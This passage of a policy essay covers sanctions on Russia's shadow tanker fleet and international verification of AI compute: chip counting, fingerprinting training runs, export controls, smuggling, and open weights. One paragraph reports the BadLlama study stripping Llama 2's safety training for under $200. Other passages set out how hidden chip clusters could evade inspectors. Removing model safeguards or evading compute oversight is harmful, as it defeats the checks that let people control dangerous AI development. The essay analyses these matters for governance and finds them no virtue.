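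Governments know a lot about this fleet. By November 2026 the European Union had listed more than 690 of its ships by name and barred them from its ports and from European services, according to FleetLeaks' *EU Sanctions Target Russian Refineries, Shadow Fleet Amid On* (2026). Yet sanctioned tankers carried 67% of Russia's seaborne crude that September (FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag, Delivering San* (2026)). The November edition of KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) puts Russia's exports of crude and oil products by sea at about 5.4 million barrels a day. Wickenden's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) reports that Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels in October, the most since December 2022. Revenue depends on world prices as well as on sanctions, but these figures suggest that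 the trade is still profitable.

European governments have had more success against false flags, which ships use to claim a nationality they don't have. Any navy may board a ship to check its nationality if it suspects the ship has none. FleetLeaks reports that the number of shadow tankers under false flags has fallen from 120 to 48 since last year. Many owners switched to the Russian flag instead. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) counts 107 vessels that joined Russia's registry between January 2025 and June 2026. Russian warships have begun to escort tankers through the English Channel, so boarding them is now more dangerous.

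On 1 December 2026 an EU naval force boarded the tanker *Soufia1* in the Arabian Sea, confirmed that it had no nationality and then released it. The power to check a ship's papers does not include the power to seize it, as gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings of Russia’s Shadow* (2026) explains. European countries have seized more than a dozen suspected tankers in 2026 under other powers. On 4 December more than 20 countries agreed to board more ships, without creating any new authority to seize them. The United States was not on the published list of supporters.

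Detection is not the main problem, because Russia can keep selling to buyers in countries such as India and China that have not joined the sanctions. The EU is now also trying to deny Russia shipping services and insurance. In November it imposed sanctions on shadow fleet owners, managers and insurers, according to *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions* (Schuler, 2026).

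The shadow fleet is also a good example of a strict rule that increases danger. Western governments wanted to reduce Russia's income, but their sanctions also pushed oil from well-insured ships onto older ones whose owners may be unable to pay for a spill. Denmark and the other countries along the route bear that risk whether or not the sanctions work. A higher price cap would probably have kept more of the oil on insured ships but also left Russia with more money.

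### Why large computing sites are the easiest part of AI to check

An AI developer needs researchers, data, algorithms and computing power. Researchers can work almost anywhere, and anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a hard drive. Computing power is easier to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons: large computing sites are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell chips, inspectors can count chips, and very few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.

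A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips uses about 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Even if a government put the site underground, the site would still need power lines and a way to release the heat, and satellites might detect these. Smaller sites are much easier to hide.

The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 sets its limits with this in mind. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of what the research group Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4. Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. The table shows what hidden groups of chips of various sizes could do if each chip ran at 40% of its top speed.

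| Hidden H100 chips | Electricity | Time to reach the limit of 10²⁴ | Time to repeat GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.02 megawatts | 5 years | 99 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 19 months |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 8 weeks |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 6 days |

Sixteen chips are therefore a fairly safe threshold at present. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary warehouse and use about as much electricity as a large office building, so satellites would probably miss them. Inspectors would have to notice that the chips were missing from the records. If a country owned five million chips and declared 99.9% of them, the other 5,000 would be enough to pass the limit in six days.

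This resembles the Foresight drafters' example of the 99.99% ban and has the same weakness. A cheat with five thousand chips would break the agreement but could do far less than developers can already do with hundreds of thousands. The chips would be decisive only if the cheat also had much better algorithms than anyone else, or if everyone else had really stopped.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

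A developer could use a declared site for a forbidden training run, so counting chips is not enough. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to detect this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to show a permitted training run that produced the same fingerprints. If 1% of the chips had been used for a forbidden run, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time.

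*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One layer uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protection. If each layer missed a violation 40% of the time and the misses were unrelated, all six would miss it only 0.4% of the time. But a state that had corrupted one layer would probably try to corrupt the others.

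Baker and colleagues admit that most of this technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined state. China also has to be confident that the monitoring devices are not American spying equipment, and the United States needs the same assurance about China. The American officials who opposed inspections of biodefence laboratories in 2001 had a similar worry.

Changes in how companies train models make violations harder to detect. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, so a device on the network cables can distinguish training from answering customers. In reinforcement learning, the model spends much of its time producing answers for a program to grade, which looks more like answering customers. Inspectors would then need to know more about the computation itself, and companies would be more reluctant to give them access.

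### The American chip controls

The largest attempt to deny an outsider the inputs for AI is the American ban on selling advanced chips to China, which began in October 2022. Officials have changed it repeatedly. Nvidia designed weaker chips that just met the limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue.

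Smugglers have evaded the controls on a large scale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. It also found that the American agency responsible had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia, a common smuggling route. In December 2025, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

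Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone diverting its AI chips. But on 3 December 2026 he told a Senate hearing that he now believes smugglers are moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He also said Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, as Newsweek reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*.

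If 140,000 chips can disappear in a year, an agreement that depends on tracking groups of 16 needs far better records than exist now. One remedy is to make chips report their location. A trusted computer sends a chip a signal and times the round trip. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a chip that replies within four milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in Beijing could not appear to be in Singapore. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the authorities would then know which buyer to investigate.

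Despite the smuggling, the controls seem to have kept China short of computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones do less work for the same power. The estimate compares two sites, so the gap between the countries could be larger or smaller.

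Chinese companies also use computing power outside China. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on Nvidia chips their employer had rented there. The controls then restricted where companies could ship chips but did much less to restrict who could rent them.

The best Chinese models are only some months behind the American ones, so the shortage has slowed Chinese developers less than the 7% figure might suggest. It has also given Huawei a large home market with little competition. When the United States restricted satellite parts, foreign satellite makers learned to do without them, and Chinese chip makers may likewise learn to do without American inputs. For now, advanced chips are much harder to copy than satellites, so denying inputs has worked better with chips than it did with satellites.

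### Open weights and cheaper training

Chip controls work best against people trying to build new models and do very little to stop people from using existing ones. Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips for months, but a single server with eight chips can run many of the models whose weights anyone can download. A developer that publishes weights therefore gives the result of that training to people who could never have obtained the chips.

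Removing a downloaded model's safeguards is also cheap. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Meta had spent millions of dollars on computing for the Llama 2 models. An inspector looking for large computing sites would not notice a project that small.

Closing markets does not help much either. A government can fine a company that publishes a dangerous model, or stop local businesses from paying for its services, but people can keep using the copies. A rule on open weights therefore has to take effect before release, while the developer still has the only copy, and bind Chinese as well as American developers.

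Control over new models also weakens gradually as training requires less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. If the trend has continued, a developer in late 2026 needs only about one sixty-fourth as much computing to match it. Sixteen hidden chips could then train such a model in about a year and a half, instead of the 99 years they would have needed with 2022 methods, and 1,000 chips could do it in nine days.

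The trend may help small secret projects less than this calculation implies. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the gain came from methods that save a lot of computing in very large training runs and far less in small ones. A secret project also has to discover new methods itself if other laboratories stop publishing them.

Members of an agreement could lower the limit on computing as methods improve, but each reduction would extend the rules to a larger number of ordinary companies and universities. Inspectors would then have many more small sites to check, a problem the Chinese government faced with foam makers.
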